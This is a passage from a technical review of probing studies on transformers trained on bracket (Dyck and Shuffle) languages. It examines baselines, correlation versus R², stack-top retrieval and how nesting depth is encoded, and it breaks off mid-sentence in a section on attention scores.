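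When the labels follow no rule, nothing a probe learns from the training positions helps it with new ones. On average, neither a linear classifier nor a six-layer MLP can do better than always guessing the most common depth. A low control score therefore gives no information about the strength of the probe. If the shuffling preserves how often each depth occurs, selectivity measures little more than the probe's lead over always guessing the most common depth. It can't show whether the real depths could be predicted from something simpler than a count.

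### How far guessing gets without counting

The 14 balanced strings of length 8 with one bracket type illustrate how guessable depth is. The table shows how many of these strings are at each depth at each position, and how many of the 112 total positions a guesser gets right if it knows only the position, or the position and the current token.

| Position | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Right from position | Right from position and token |
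|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 28 | 48 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 89 | 96 |

Guessing depth 1 everywhere is correct at 48 positions (43%). Guessing the most common depth at each position is correct at 89 (79%). Position helps this much because depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, and every string must start at depth 1 and end at depth 0. Using the current token as well raises the number of correct guesses to 96 (86%). At position 2, for example, an opener means depth 2 and a closer means depth 0.

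A linear probe can do all of this because the residual stream contains the token and position vectors from the start. If the position vectors are distinct enough, the probe can score each depth by adding a position score and a token score. At even positions other than the last, it gives depths 0 and 2 equal position scores and uses the token score to choose between them. At odd positions, it always chooses depth 1. This reproduces the 96 right answers, and it would work on the network's input, before any attention.

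Under the shuffled-label control, this guesser would have a selectivity of about 43 points (86 minus 43). Singh reports 48.8 points for a linear probe on Dyck-1. The strings in that study have 2 to 50 tokens, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a selectivity of that size is possible without any counting.

Guessing gets harder as strings grow. For the 132 balanced strings of length 12, the same three guessers are right 36%, 72% and 76% of the time. The mix of lengths matters too. Jiang trains on strings of exactly 40 tokens that must close by the end, so position is a strong clue near both ends. With mixed lengths, it is a strong clue only near the start. A study therefore needs to compute the baseline on its own strings by training the same probe on only the token and the position.

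Overall accuracy also doesn't show where the errors are. The 86% guesser never answers 3 or 4, so it is wrong at all nine positions with those depths. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy at each depth so that rare depths count as much as common ones, is only 55%. Jiang reports both measures, and they differ by up to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 for brackets in Python code, where deep nesting is rare.

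### Correlation and explained variance

Ridge regression returns numbers, so accuracy isn't the natural score. Researchers use two others, which can disagree completely. Pearson's r measures how closely the predictions follow a straight line when plotted against the true depths:

r = Σ (d − d̄)(d̂ − m) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² · Σ (d̂ − m)² )

Here d̄ is the mean true depth and m is the mean prediction. R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean true depth of the test positions:

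R² = 1 − Σ (d − d̂)² / Σ (d − d̄)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does only as well as guessing the mean has an R² of 0. A probe that does worse than that has a negative R², with no lower limit.

Suppose the true depths at three positions are 5, 6 and 7 and the probe predicts 1, 1.5 and 2. The predictions rise linearly with the true depths, so r is exactly 1, even though every prediction is far too low. The errors are 4, 4.5 and 5, whose squares add up to 61.25. The true depths differ from their mean by 1, 0 and 1, whose squares add up to 2. R² is therefore 1 − 61.25/2, or about −30.

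Sharma and colleagues use r as their main score for depth and tree distance and report R² in an appendix. On longer and deeper strings, r stays positive but R² is negative. They argue that R² is misleading here because the mean depth rises from about 1 to about 5 on the deeper strings. But a shift in the mean can't make R² negative by itself, because a probe that read depth correctly would have an R² of 1 on both shallow and deep strings. The negative values mean that the probe did worse on the new strings than a constant guess at their mean depth.

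A positive r suggests that some trace of depth survives on the new strings. It can't establish that the probe found a depth code with a fixed scale, which a network would need to tell depth 9 from a limit of 10. A network that stored only d/i, the ratio of depth to position, would produce this combination of scores. If most of the probe's training positions were near 10, it could learn to multiply the ratio by 10, and it would then read depth 8 at position 40 as 2. Among positions near 40, it would rank depths correctly but on the wrong scale.

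Correlation needs the same baseline as accuracy. On the 112 positions above, a linear regression on token and position alone reaches an r of 0.71 and an R² of 0.50.

### Checks for a convincing study

Probing an untrained network is the most direct test of whether training put the information there. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained recurrent network, fed with ELMo's word vectors, tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The gap should be similarly small for brackets. Before training, a transformer's attention scores are usually small, so each head roughly averages its value vectors over the prefix. Openers and closers have different vectors, so a probe can recover the share p of openers from the average, and the ratio of depth to position, d/i, equals 2p − 1. A random network may therefore already contain both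 the position vector and the ratio that the hand-built networks compute.

The token-and-position baseline tests whether a probe could be guessing depth from the input, and a compiled model tests for the opposite error, in which a probe misses a depth that is there. Tiwari and colleagues used Tracr to compile a Dyck-1 program into a transformer, and their probes recovered its depth both as a category and as a number. They call this conclusive evidence that the set-up works, but a positive control only shows that a probe can succeed when the network computes something equivalent to depth. Showing that the probe fails otherwise would need a negative control. The network of Yao and colleagues would be a good candidate, because it cancels matched pairs without ever computing depth.

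Rules of thumb that work only in the probe's training range fail on longer and deeper strings. Sharma and colleagues train probes on strings of up to 64 tokens and test them on strings of at least 128. They also train probes on strings of depth 4 or less and test them on strings that reach depth 8 or more. These strings are new to the probe, but the transformer was trained on strings of up to 512 tokens. The tests therefore show whether what the probe learned still works on longer and deeper strings, but not how the transformer represents strings unlike any it was trained on.

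When a probe predicts the type of the bracket on top of the stack, closing brackets need a separate score, because an opening bracket is itself the top of the stack and the probe can copy its type. The 14 balanced bracket patterns of length 8 have 112 positions in total. The stack is non-empty at 84 of them, and 56 of those are opening brackets. A probe that copies the type at those 56 and guesses at random at the other 28 would be right 83% of the time with two bracket types and 68% with twenty. At the closing brackets alone, it would be right 50% or 5% of the time.

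The table shows how the four main bracket studies compare.

| Check | Tiwari and colleagues | Singh | Sharma and colleagues | Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled depth labels | Yes | Yes | No | Not listed among the controls |
| Untrained network | No | No | No | Not listed among the controls |
| Token-and-position baseline | No | No | No, but plots scores along the string | In part: accuracy per position and balanced accuracy |
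| Compiled model | Yes, for Dyck-1 | No | No | Not listed among the controls |
| Longer or deeper strings | No | No | Both, for the probes | Longer strings, for task accuracy and ablations |
| Separate scores where the current token or the count gives no answer | No | No | Yes, for attention to the stack top at closers | Yes, for the type of the stack top |

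## Can depth and tree distance be read from trained models?

Probes recover nesting depth well from transformers trained on counter languages, and less well from transformers trained on several bracket types that must nest inside each other. They do poorly at recovering tree distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting defines. The choice of test strings and the design of the control account for part of these scores.

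### Depth in counter languages

Tiwari and colleagues trained transformers with one layer and four attention heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They then ran 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens through each network, saved the last layer's output at every position, and trained their depth probes on it. The networks compute their predictions from this same output. For Shuffle-6, they trained six separate probes on it, one for each bracket type.

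Singh trained networks of the same kind, with 64 numbers per position, on Shuffle-k for every k from 2 to 8. All of them predicted the legal next tokens perfectly on validation strings by the 25th pass through the training data. Singh also tabulates the selectivity of linear probes, which is their accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on random labels, and credits these figures to Tiwari and colleagues. Since a probe's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the control's accuracy can be at most 100% minus the selectivity, and the last column shows this limit.

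| Language | Depth of which bracket type | Selectivity (points) | Highest possible control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the only one | 48.8 | 51.2% |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7 | 31.3% |
| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6 | 16.4% |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8 | 14.2% |

The control's accuracy can't be below zero, so the Shuffle-6 probe must have been at least 85.8% accurate. That is high for a linear probe that has to pick one depth out of several.

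Selectivity rises with the number of bracket types, perhaps because a network with more counters to track has to represent each one more distinctly. The rise could also come from the control, and the Shuffle-6 figure suggests that some of it does.

If the random labels kept the natural frequency of each depth, the control probe would learn to predict the most common depth everywhere. On Shuffle-6, this would be right more than 14.2% of the time if the six bracket types are equally common. In a string of 50 brackets, the total depth over all types averages at most 12.5, which happens when 25 opening brackets come before 25 closing ones. The depth of each type therefore averages at most 2.1. If no single depth covered more than 14.2% of positions, the depths would have to spread almost evenly over 0 to 6, and their average would be at least 3.

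The control therefore did worse than a constant guess. The random labels must have changed either how often each depth occurs or which number stands for which depth. Labels spread evenly over all possible depths would have this effect, and the control's score would then fall as the number of possible depths grew. Selectivities can be compared across languages only if the controls are equally strong.

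### What position and token would explain

A probe can also guess the depth from the current token and its position, even if the network does no counting. On Dyck-1 strings of length 8, guessing this way beats a constant guess by 43 points, close to the selectivity of 48.8.

With two bracket types, position gives away less. It determines whether the sum of the two depths is odd or even, but not the parity of either one. There are 588 Shuffle-2 strings of length 8. For the depth of one chosen type, the three kinds of guess compare as follows:

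| What the guesser knows | Dyck-1, length 8 | Shuffle-2, length 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always gives the most common depth) | 43% | 46% |
| Position | 79% | 55% |
| Position and current token | 86% | 70% |

The lead over a constant guess falls from 43 points to 24. Guessing from position and token could therefore explain most of the Dyck-1 selectivity, but it can't explain why selectivity rises with a second bracket type. The strings in the study are longer, which makes guessing harder in both languages.

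Memorisation is also a weaker objection when there are more bracket types. Shuffle-6 has 46,656 ways to open six brackets in a row, far more than the 8,000 strings on which Tiwari and colleagues trained their probes, so the probes must have picked up information in the vectors that carries over to new prefixes. Without a baseline on the same strings, it is unknown how much of that information the network computed and how much a probe could reconstruct from token and position.

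### Depth with several bracket types

Sharma and colleagues trained their two-layer networks, with one attention head per layer, on 10,000 Dyck-(20, 10) strings for 500,000 steps. The networks' long-distance accuracy, measured on closers at least ten positions after their openers, was 98.2% to 100%, depending on the width of the vectors.

The ridge regression for depth and the structural probe for tree distance both take the second layer's residual stream as input. The table gives the scores for the network with 64 numbers per position. The last column is the variance of the true values, calculated from the other figures as the mean squared error divided by 1 − R².

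| Variable | Test strings | r | R² | Mean squared error | Variance of the true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | In-distribution | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Depth | Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 22.78 | 7.1 |
| Depth | Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 16.14 | 8.1 |
| Tree distance | In-distribution | 0.35 | −0.17 | 1.53 | 1.3 |
| Tree distance | Longer | 0.18 | −1.98 | 41.47 | 13.9 |
| Tree distance | Deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 | 18.76 | 8.6 |

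The depth probe is typically off by about 0.8 of a level on in-distribution strings and by about 4 levels on deeper ones. Sharma and colleagues give the mean depth as about 1 in-distribution and about 5 on the deeper strings, so a probe that always predicted 1 would have a mean squared error of about 24 on the deeper strings. The actual mean squared error is 16, so the predictions do rise on deeper strings, but not nearly enough.

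### Which strings the scores come from

The in-distribution mean depth of about 1 conflicts with a literal reading of the paper's description of its string generator. On that reading, the generator picks evenly among 20 openers and the one legal closer at every depth between 0 and 10, so it opens a new bracket 20 times in 21. Strings would quickly climb to depth 10 and stay near it. The chance of going straight from depth 9 back to 0, which takes nine closers in a row, is about 1 in 800 billion.

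The paper's statistics rule this out. Sharma and colleagues report a mean length of 51.9 tokens, and 567 of 1,000 strings never go deeper than 4.

A generator that flips a fair coin to choose between opening and closing, and at depth 0 between stopping and continuing, fits much better. Each stretch from depth 0 back to depth 0 averages 20 tokens, and a string has two stretches on average, so the mean length is 40. A quarter of the strings are a single pair such as `()`. Leaving these out raises the mean length to 52.7, and about 556 in 1,000 of the remaining strings stay at depth 4 or less. Both figures are within sampling error of the reported ones.

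But the mean depth over all positions would then be about 5. It falls to about 1.3 only among the strings that stay at depth 4 or less, where the variance of the depth is 1.06, close to the 1.07 in the table. The in-distribution scores therefore probably come from these shallow strings alone. This would fit the method of Sharma and colleagues, who train the probe on strings of depth 4 or less before testing it on deeper ones. This explanation is inferred from arithmetic, and their published code would show whether it is correct.

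An R² of 0.44 is less impressive on shallow strings, where a probe can explain part of the variance in depth just from whether the current token opens or closes. Each opener is one level deeper than its matching closer, so openers are on average one level deeper than closers. Predicting the mean depth for each kind of token reduces the variance by 0.25, from 1.07 to 0.82, which gives an R² of 0.23 and an r of 0.48.

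Position can improve the prediction further. On balanced strings of length 8, a linear regression on token and position alone reaches an R² of 0.50, slightly better than the probe on the trained network. The comparison is reasonable because shallow strings from the fair-coin generator average between nine and ten tokens, although their lengths vary, which makes position less informative.

The paper contains another hint that position matters. When Sharma and colleagues plot the depth probe's r separately for each part of the string, it stays at around 0.40 to 0.45, which they describe as weak linear decodability, compared with 0.67 for the strings as a whole. Part of the overall correlation presumably arises because strings start and end shallow.

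### Harder languages

Sharma and colleagues also trained networks on four languages with more bracket types, a larger maximum depth, or both. They report R² for depth on in-distribution strings.

| Language | Long-distance accuracy | R² for depth |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 0.887 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.81% | 0.846 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.93% | 0.711 |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.86% | 0.716 |

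All four scores are well above the 0.44 for the baseline language, but depth may still be harder to read in the harder languages, because R² depends on how much the true depths vary. If these scores cover all the test strings and not only the shallow ones, the variance of the depth on Dyck-(40, 10) would be about 8.4 with the fair-coin generator. An R² of 0.711 would then give a mean squared error of about 2.4, four times as large as on the baseline.

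The harder languages still provide better evidence that the vectors encode depth. Depth has a variance of 8.4 in these languages, and whether the current token opens or closes a bracket explains only 3% of it. Position could still help near the two ends of a string, but a probe that explains 71% to 89% of the variance is probably using something closer to a count.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth becomes harder to extract as the number of bracket types grows. The two languages with 40 types support this, because they have almost the same R² despite very different maximum depths. All four networks use vectors of 64 numbers, so more types leave less room for everything else. But the table contains one training run per language, and only Dyck-(20, 18) and Dyck-(40, 18) differ in the number of types alone.

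### Tree distance

The tree distance between two brackets can be small even when they are far apart in the string. The outer brackets of `([{}])` are two steps apart in the tree, although four brackets lie between them. Reading this distance from a pair of vectors is a stricter test of hierarchical structure than reading depth, because the probe must recover the relation between two positions.

The trained networks don't pass this test. Even on familiar strings, the probe's R² is −0.17, worse than a constant guess. This may be partly because the probe uses unsquared distances and has no constant term to correct its average prediction. But correcting the scale and offset would help only a little. With an r of 0.35, the best straight-line adjustment of the predictions would raise R² to just 0.12.

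On longer and deeper strings, r falls to 0.18 and 0.19. Sharma and colleagues take the positive r and negative R² as a sign that the probes preserve the order of the distances but not their size. With correlations this low, the order is only weakly preserved.

### Smaller probes and the timing of training

A probe can fail on new strings because it has overfitted to accidental patterns in its training data. To test for this, Sharma and colleagues fitted more restricted depth probes. Some had a stronger penalty on large weights, up to 1,000 times the original. Others could use only the principal components of the residual stream, the directions along which its vectors vary most.

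None of these probes reached a positive R² on longer or deeper strings, and all had a lower r on those strings than in-distribution, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the failure. Restricting the probe to the ten largest principal components also lowered the in-distribution R² from 0.44 to 0.08, so most of what the full probe uses lies in directions along which the vectors vary little.

All of these probes are linear, so they don't show whether an MLP would recover depth on the new strings. An MLP might if the network stores depth on an arc or as a ratio to position, because a linear probe can fit either one only over a narrow range.

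The depth signal appears early in training. For the network with 64 numbers per position, the depth probe's r levels off within the first 5,000 of the 500,000 steps, or about 64 passes through the training strings. The network's task accuracy and its attention to the most recent unclosed bracket level off in the same period. Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the hierarchical variables can be read before the network has fully learned the task. But the three curves level off together, so they don't establish that the network learned depth first and built on it. Measuring what training contributed would also require the probe's score on the untrained network.

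### Why counters are easier to read

The two kinds of language require different information at the output. A Shuffle-k network needs information about all k counters in its final vector at every position. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a single layer can supply it by computing the ratio of depth to position separately for each bracket type. The prediction requires only the sign of each ratio, but the layer computes the size too. In a network they trained on Shuffle-2, the attention was close to uniform, and its outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with the two ratios. The network has no later layer that could replace these ratios, so a probe on the output gets them almost directly, along with whatever the vector contains about position.

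To make perfect predictions in Dyck-(k, m), as Hewitt and colleagues define it, a network needs only the type of the bracket on top of the stack and whether the stack is empty, partly full or full. A network trained on Dyck-(20, 10) should make the same prediction at depths 2 and 7 if the top bracket has the same type, so its final vector need not distinguish the two depths.

Depth may still be useful earlier in such a network. In the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues, for example, the second layer matches positions of equal depth. Sharma and colleagues take their depth scores from the second layer, where the network may already have done this matching, so a probe on the first layer's output could give a higher score.

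Jiang's Dyck-2 networks support the general point, since the type of the stack top was easy to read only in the networks that had to output it. The comparison between the counter and typed-bracket studies is much less controlled, because they also differ in number of layers, training target, string length and kind of probe, any of which could affect how well a probe reads depth. Training one architecture on Shuffle-20 and on Dyck-20, with the same training target and probe, would separate the effect of the language from the other differences.

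## Can the top open bracket, and those beneath it, be read out?

When the current token is an opening bracket, that bracket is the top of the stack, so only scores at closing brackets can show that a network has retrieved anything. Most published scores combine opening and closing brackets.

### Which positions the scores cover

Sharma and colleagues read the type of the bracket at the top of the stack with a linear classifier (logistic regression) fitted to the last layer's output. The accuracy they report, pooled over all positions, is 1.000 on in-distribution strings, longer strings and deeper strings, and 0.9999 on each of the four harder languages.

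Under the fair-coin generator that best fits their string statistics, about 10 of every 19 positions with a non-empty stack hold an opening bracket. Copying the current bracket's type at those positions and guessing at the rest would score about 55%, and a pooled score of 90% could mean only 79% at closing brackets. But a score that rounds to 1.000 allows errors at no more than about 0.1% of closing brackets, so the lack of separate scores for opening and closing brackets matters little here.

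The paper's plot of accuracy along the string also shows a fall to 97.1% at the end, which is hard to reconcile with the perfect overall score. Either that last stretch holds fewer than 2% of the positions, so that the overall score still rounds to 1.000, or the two figures come from different samples.

An earlier study did separate the cases. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer and compared their second-layer attention with a stack. Their compatibility measure covers only closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. A string passes if, at each of these, at least one head gives its highest weight to the stack top. (The code printed in the paper also checks opening brackets, which would make the test stricter.) A network with a start token passed on all strings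 of the lengths it had trained on and on most longer ones. An otherwise identical network without that token was nearly as accurate at the training lengths but showed almost no compatibility.

### Where the second layer attends

Sharma and colleagues also read the stack top directly from attention, by measuring the weight that the second layer's only head puts on its true position. This measure needs no training, so it can't overfit. In the networks with 64 numbers per position, the weight averages about 0.98 to 0.997, compared with about 0.013 if the head spread its attention equally. The weight stays near 1 on longer and deeper strings, and blocking this attention ruins the network's long-distance predictions.

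This score is harder to split into easy and hard cases because the paper computes it at "closing-bracket queries", which could mean either the closing bracket itself or the position before it, where the network predicts that bracket. The paper describes the attention as landing on the matching opener, which suggests the position before. In `( [ ] { ( ) } )`, for example, the `}` at position 7 matches the `{` at position 4, which is the top of the stack at position 6 but has been popped by position 7.

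On this reading, some queries are easy. When a closing bracket directly follows its opener, the query position holds that opener, so the head only has to attend to the query position itself. The fair-coin generator closes about 55% of openers immediately. Even if the head were perfect on these, an overall average of 0.98 would require an average weight of about 0.96 on the remaining queries, so most of the attention must go to the right position there too.

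Long-distance accuracy avoids the problem. If a closing bracket is at least ten positions after its opener, everything between them is balanced, so the token just before the closing bracket must be another closing bracket. Every prediction included in this measure therefore requires retrieval.

The attention pattern matches the two-layer network that Yao and colleagues built by hand. Sharma and colleagues describe first-layer attention as diffuse, which fits the hand-built network, whose first layer computes depth by even averaging. Yao and colleagues also use their construction to explain why Ebrahimi and colleagues found the pattern less consistently on deeper strings. The second layer has to match depths, and they argue that it is hard to learn a depth code that extends beyond the training depths.

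The attention weight gives the position of the top open bracket, and the logistic probe decodes the bracket's type from the output. Neither shows whether the head copied the type from that position.

### The output matrix is already a probe

Any network that predicts closing brackets well will get a nearly perfect score from a linear probe on its last layer. The output matrix has one row u_c and one constant b_c for each token c. From the final vector h, the network gives the closing bracket of type c the score

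s_c = u_c · h + b_c

A linear probe for the type of the stack top computes the same kind of score for each type and picks the highest. Keeping only the rows for the k closing brackets therefore gives such a probe without training. If the scores at position 6 were −3 for `)`, −2 for `]` and 4 for `}`, this probe would correctly pick "curly".

The probe is right whenever the network scores the legal closing bracket above the illegal ones, even if it scores an opening bracket higher. Training on the actual next token favours this ranking at every position with a non-empty stack, even when an opening bracket comes next, because an illegal closing bracket never follows. The networks of Sharma and colleagues have a long-distance accuracy of 98.2% to 100%, so some linear classifier must be at least that accurate at the positions where this was measured.

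The argument assumes that there is nothing nonlinear between the vector and the output matrix. Some transformers apply a final layer normalisation at that point, which can change the ranking slightly if constants are added to the output scores. Sharma and colleagues normalise after each component, inside the layers, so in the usual design only the output matrix would come after the vector. A fitted probe won't have exactly the same weights as the output matrix, but with enough examples it should do about as well.

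The stack-top probe's scores on longer and deeper strings follow in the same way, because the network's long-distance accuracy is at least 99.4% on both and it uses the same output matrix for every string. This reasoning doesn't apply to depth, because a network can make perfect predictions without encoding depth in its final vector. A weak depth probe is therefore informative about the network, while a perfect stack-top probe mainly confirms that the probe and its labels work.

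Sharma and colleagues also replaced one opening bracket with another type and applied the probe, trained on unaltered strings, to the altered strings. At the point of the swap, the probe's output matched the altered stack in 100% of cases and the original stack in 0%. The depth probe's readings did not change, as expected, since a bracket's type does not affect depth.

This rules out a probe that relied on something other than type, such as position, but it adds little evidence about retrieval. If "the point of the swap" means the replaced bracket itself, the stack top is the current token. If it means the position from which the network predicts the matching closing bracket, the choice of examples largely determines the result, because the test used only strings where the swap made the network miss the original closing bracket. The scores that a final-layer probe can use had therefore already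 changed.

### What earlier layers could show

Probing after each component would show where the type of the top open bracket can first be read out. In the network of Yao and colleagues, this should be possible at closing brackets only after second-layer attention.

The baseline for this comparison is well above chance. If the first layer averages its value vectors evenly over the prefix, a linear probe can compute, for each bracket type, the number of openers minus the number of closers, divided by the position. The result is positive for every type that is still open, so it shows which types are on the stack but not their order. At depth d, this leaves d candidates for the top bracket if all the types differ.

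With the fair-coin generator, closing brackets lead to each depth from 0 to 9 equally often. Picking one open type at random would be right 1/d of the time at depth d, or about 31% on average over depths 1 to 9, compared with 5% for guessing among all twenty types. A probe of an untrained network with roughly even attention might already score 31%, so a probe of a trained network's first layer would have to score higher to show that the network had begun to find the stack top.

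Jiang's Dyck-2 probes avoid this problem by using only positions where the answer can't be worked out from the counts. The output-matrix argument doesn't guarantee the probes' high score after the third layer, because the model has a fourth layer.

Work on richer grammars shows what a profile across layers can reveal. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels. At each level, a hidden symbol expands into two or three symbols of the level below, and the network sees only the bottom row. The network is trained to predict the last token, so it never outputs the hidden symbols, and its output matrix can't serve as a probe for them.

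Early in training, the network relied on neighbouring tokens and used only its first few layers. Later, the most abstract hidden symbols became readable in the middle layers, while the remaining layers refined the prediction. Probing only the last layer would have missed this difference between layers. Bracket networks could be tested in the same way. If a network retrieves the stack top in its first layer, as one trained by Sharma and colleagues seems to do, the probe's score should jump earlier.

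### Carrying the stack or looking it up

A recurrent network has to carry all the open brackets beneath the top one in its state, and a full Dyck-(20, 10) stack takes about 43 bits. A transformer can instead look these brackets up in the input.

Hewitt and colleagues constructed recurrent networks that hold the whole stack in this way. A simple recurrent network needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m numbers for Dyck-(k, m), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. An LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its memory keeps and adds, needs half as many. For Dyck-(20, 10), the simple network needs 280 numbers and the LSTM needs 140.

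Yao and colleagues tested whether looking brackets up saves memory in trained networks. They trained on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens and tested on strings of up to 1,400, scoring only the closing brackets. A two-layer transformer needed 20 numbers per layer to pass 90% accuracy and 30 to pass 95%, while a one-layer LSTM needed 40 and 50.

The transformer stores more than these figures include. It has two layers and keeps the vectors of every earlier position available for attention, so its total memory grows with the length of the string. The saving applies to the vector at a single position, which is also what a probe receives.

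The comparison across sixteen languages is more telling. Yao and colleagues varied the number of bracket types from 2 to 128 and the maximum depth from 3 to 15, and allowed at most 50 numbers per layer. The transformers stayed above 99.9% on strings of the training lengths and above 94% on longer ones. The LSTM fell below 80% on three languages:

| Language | Bits in a full stack | Numbers in the LSTM construction |
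|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(128, 10) | 70 | 200 |
| Dyck-(32, 15) | 75 | 210 |
| Dyck-(128, 15) | 105 | 300 |

These are the three languages with the largest full stacks. The next largest, Dyck-(32, 10), takes 50 bits. An LSTM that has to carry the stack should fail in this order, while a transformer that looks up brackets should be less affected. The experiment didn't probe either network, so this is indirect evidence about what their vectors contain.

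### An LSTM trained to expose its stack

The closest direct test of deeper stack elements used an LSTM. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained it to predict the legal next tokens of Dyck-2 strings of 2 to 50 tokens and depth at most 10. They added ten linear classifiers to its output, one to classify each of the top ten places on the stack as "round", "square" or "empty".

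The classifiers trained together with the network. The total loss was

loss = prediction loss + (1/20) · average classifier loss

The classifiers recovered the stack elements on new strings of the training lengths and on strings of 52 to 150 tokens. For each place in the stack, a string counted as correct only if the classifier was right at every position. A separate score covered only strings deep enough to fill that place, since "empty" would otherwise be an easy answer for the lower places.

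Although the paper calls this probing, the network is not frozen as it would be for an ordinary probe. The extra loss also changes the LSTM's own weights, which trains it to store the stack in a form that linear classifiers can read. The experiment shows that an LSTM can hold ten elements in such a form while doing its main task. An LSTM trained only to predict the next token must hold the same information if it predicts perfectly, but it could store that information in a form that is harder to read.

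A network with one hidden layer of 32 units recovered depth from a trained LSTM's memory with 100% accuracy at every position. Depth alone would not distinguish the 1,024 full stacks of Dyck-(2, 10), which all have depth 10. The same study did not run stack classifiers on its transformers.

### Probing a transformer for the deeper brackets

No published study seems to have probed a transformer trained on Dyck-k for the second or deeper stack elements. The nearest result comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which trained transformers on artificial grammars with several levels of hidden symbols. Probes recovered the hidden symbols above each token in the parse tree, level by level, and almost exactly at the positions where a hidden symbol's span ends.

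The unclosed brackets around a position are also its ancestors in a tree. In some grammars, the next token after a span ends can depend on the symbol above that span. But in Dyck-k, the brackets beneath the top of the stack don't affect the next token, so training gives the network less reason to store them at that position.

Storing the brackets beneath the top one in the final vector would not help a two-layer network, because no later layer reads that vector and it affects only the prediction at its own position. Second-layer attention at later positions can, however, read the first layer's output. A deeper network could use information about the lower brackets. For example, each opening bracket could store the type of the bracket beneath it, and the matching closing bracket could later fetch that type as the new stack top. The second stack element would then be readable at opening brackets,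 as in a linked list.

Limited capacity wouldn't prevent any of this, since even the smallest networks of Sharma and colleagues have 16 numbers per position. At the usual 32 bits each, these could in principle hold 43 bits many times over.

To settle the question, a researcher could train networks with two and four layers on Dyck-(20, 10) and fit a separate classifier for each place on the stack after every component. The test strings would have to rule out answers from bracket counts. At depth 2, a probe that knows the top and the set of open types can deduce the whole stack. The test should therefore use pairs such as

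`( [ { ( )` and `[ ( { ( )`

Both prefixes have the same length, the same brackets in different orders, and `{` at the top of the stack. They also permit the same next tokens. The second stack element is `[` in one and `(` in the other, so a probe that uses only the bracket counts and the top element would identify it correctly half the time.

An untrained network would be a necessary control, because uneven attention could preserve some of the order by accident. An LSTM trained on the same strings would be a positive control. A transformer trained with the extra loss used by Bhattamishra and colleagues would show whether the architecture can store a readable stack when training rewards it.

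The probe's loss would also show how much information it recovers. With twenty equally likely types, each element holds log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. If a classifier's average loss on new strings is 1.3 bits, it has recovered about 3 bits of that element. If the transformer looks up each bracket, the probes should recover about 4.3 bits for the stack top after retrieval and, on the matched pairs, none for the lower elements. If it carries the stack as a recurrent network does, the same probes should recover several elements at once, and their total should approach 43 bits on full stacks.

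## In what form is depth stored, and does it match the constructions?

Depth can be read from a transformer's vectors in many different codes, so a high probe score doesn't show which one the network uses. The hand-built transformers store depth as a ratio to position, as a point on an arc or as a one-hot code, and a linear probe can read each of these if the vector also contains the right additional information. To find out which form training produces, researchers have to examine the vectors themselves. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) have done this most closely so far, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They mainly asked whether a simplified picture of a network predicts its behaviour on new inputs, and most of their examples come from bracket transformers.

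They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on 200,000 strings of Dyck-(20, 10). Each position is represented by 32 numbers, the smallest width they tried that consistently gave more than 99% accuracy on new strings. The networks use a start token and a separate learned vector for each position.

Most of the analysis concerns the second layer, where the head has to find the top of the stack. Friedman and colleagues ran 1,000 training strings through a network, collected the head's keys and queries, and computed their singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the total squared length of the keys and queries lies along each one. A plot of the keys and queries along the first few directions therefore shows their most prominent features.

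### An uneven average in the first layer

In Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction, the first layer averages +1 for openers and −1 for closers evenly over the prefix. The trained head also attends broadly, but gives the start token more weight than other positions. In preliminary experiments without a start token, the first bracket received the extra weight instead.

This extra weight could supply the information about length that the ratio lacks. The start token's share of the attention does so in the network that Hayakawa and Sato built without position codes. The networks of Friedman and colleagues also have position vectors, which could supply the same information. Their plots don't show which source the networks use.

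The value vectors differ more clearly from the construction. Openers and closers lie on opposite sides of the plot, as the +1 and −1 would suggest. But the most prominent directions also vary with position, and each of the forty brackets has its own cluster, though the construction needs neither position nor bracket type in these values.

If the values include bracket type, their average over the prefix indicates which types are still open. The second layer could use this to narrow down the possible closing brackets, and Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may be running another method alongside the depth calculation. A simpler explanation is that type and position are in the residual stream from the start, and next-token training gives the value matrix little reason to filter them out.

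### Direction for depth, length for position

In the second layer, the direction of a key or query depends on the depth at its position, and its length grows with the position. Depth is also a direction in the construction, where each depth has its own angle on an arc. The construction handles position differently, by adding the term j/n to the score for position j. In the trained network, the attention score of position i for position j is

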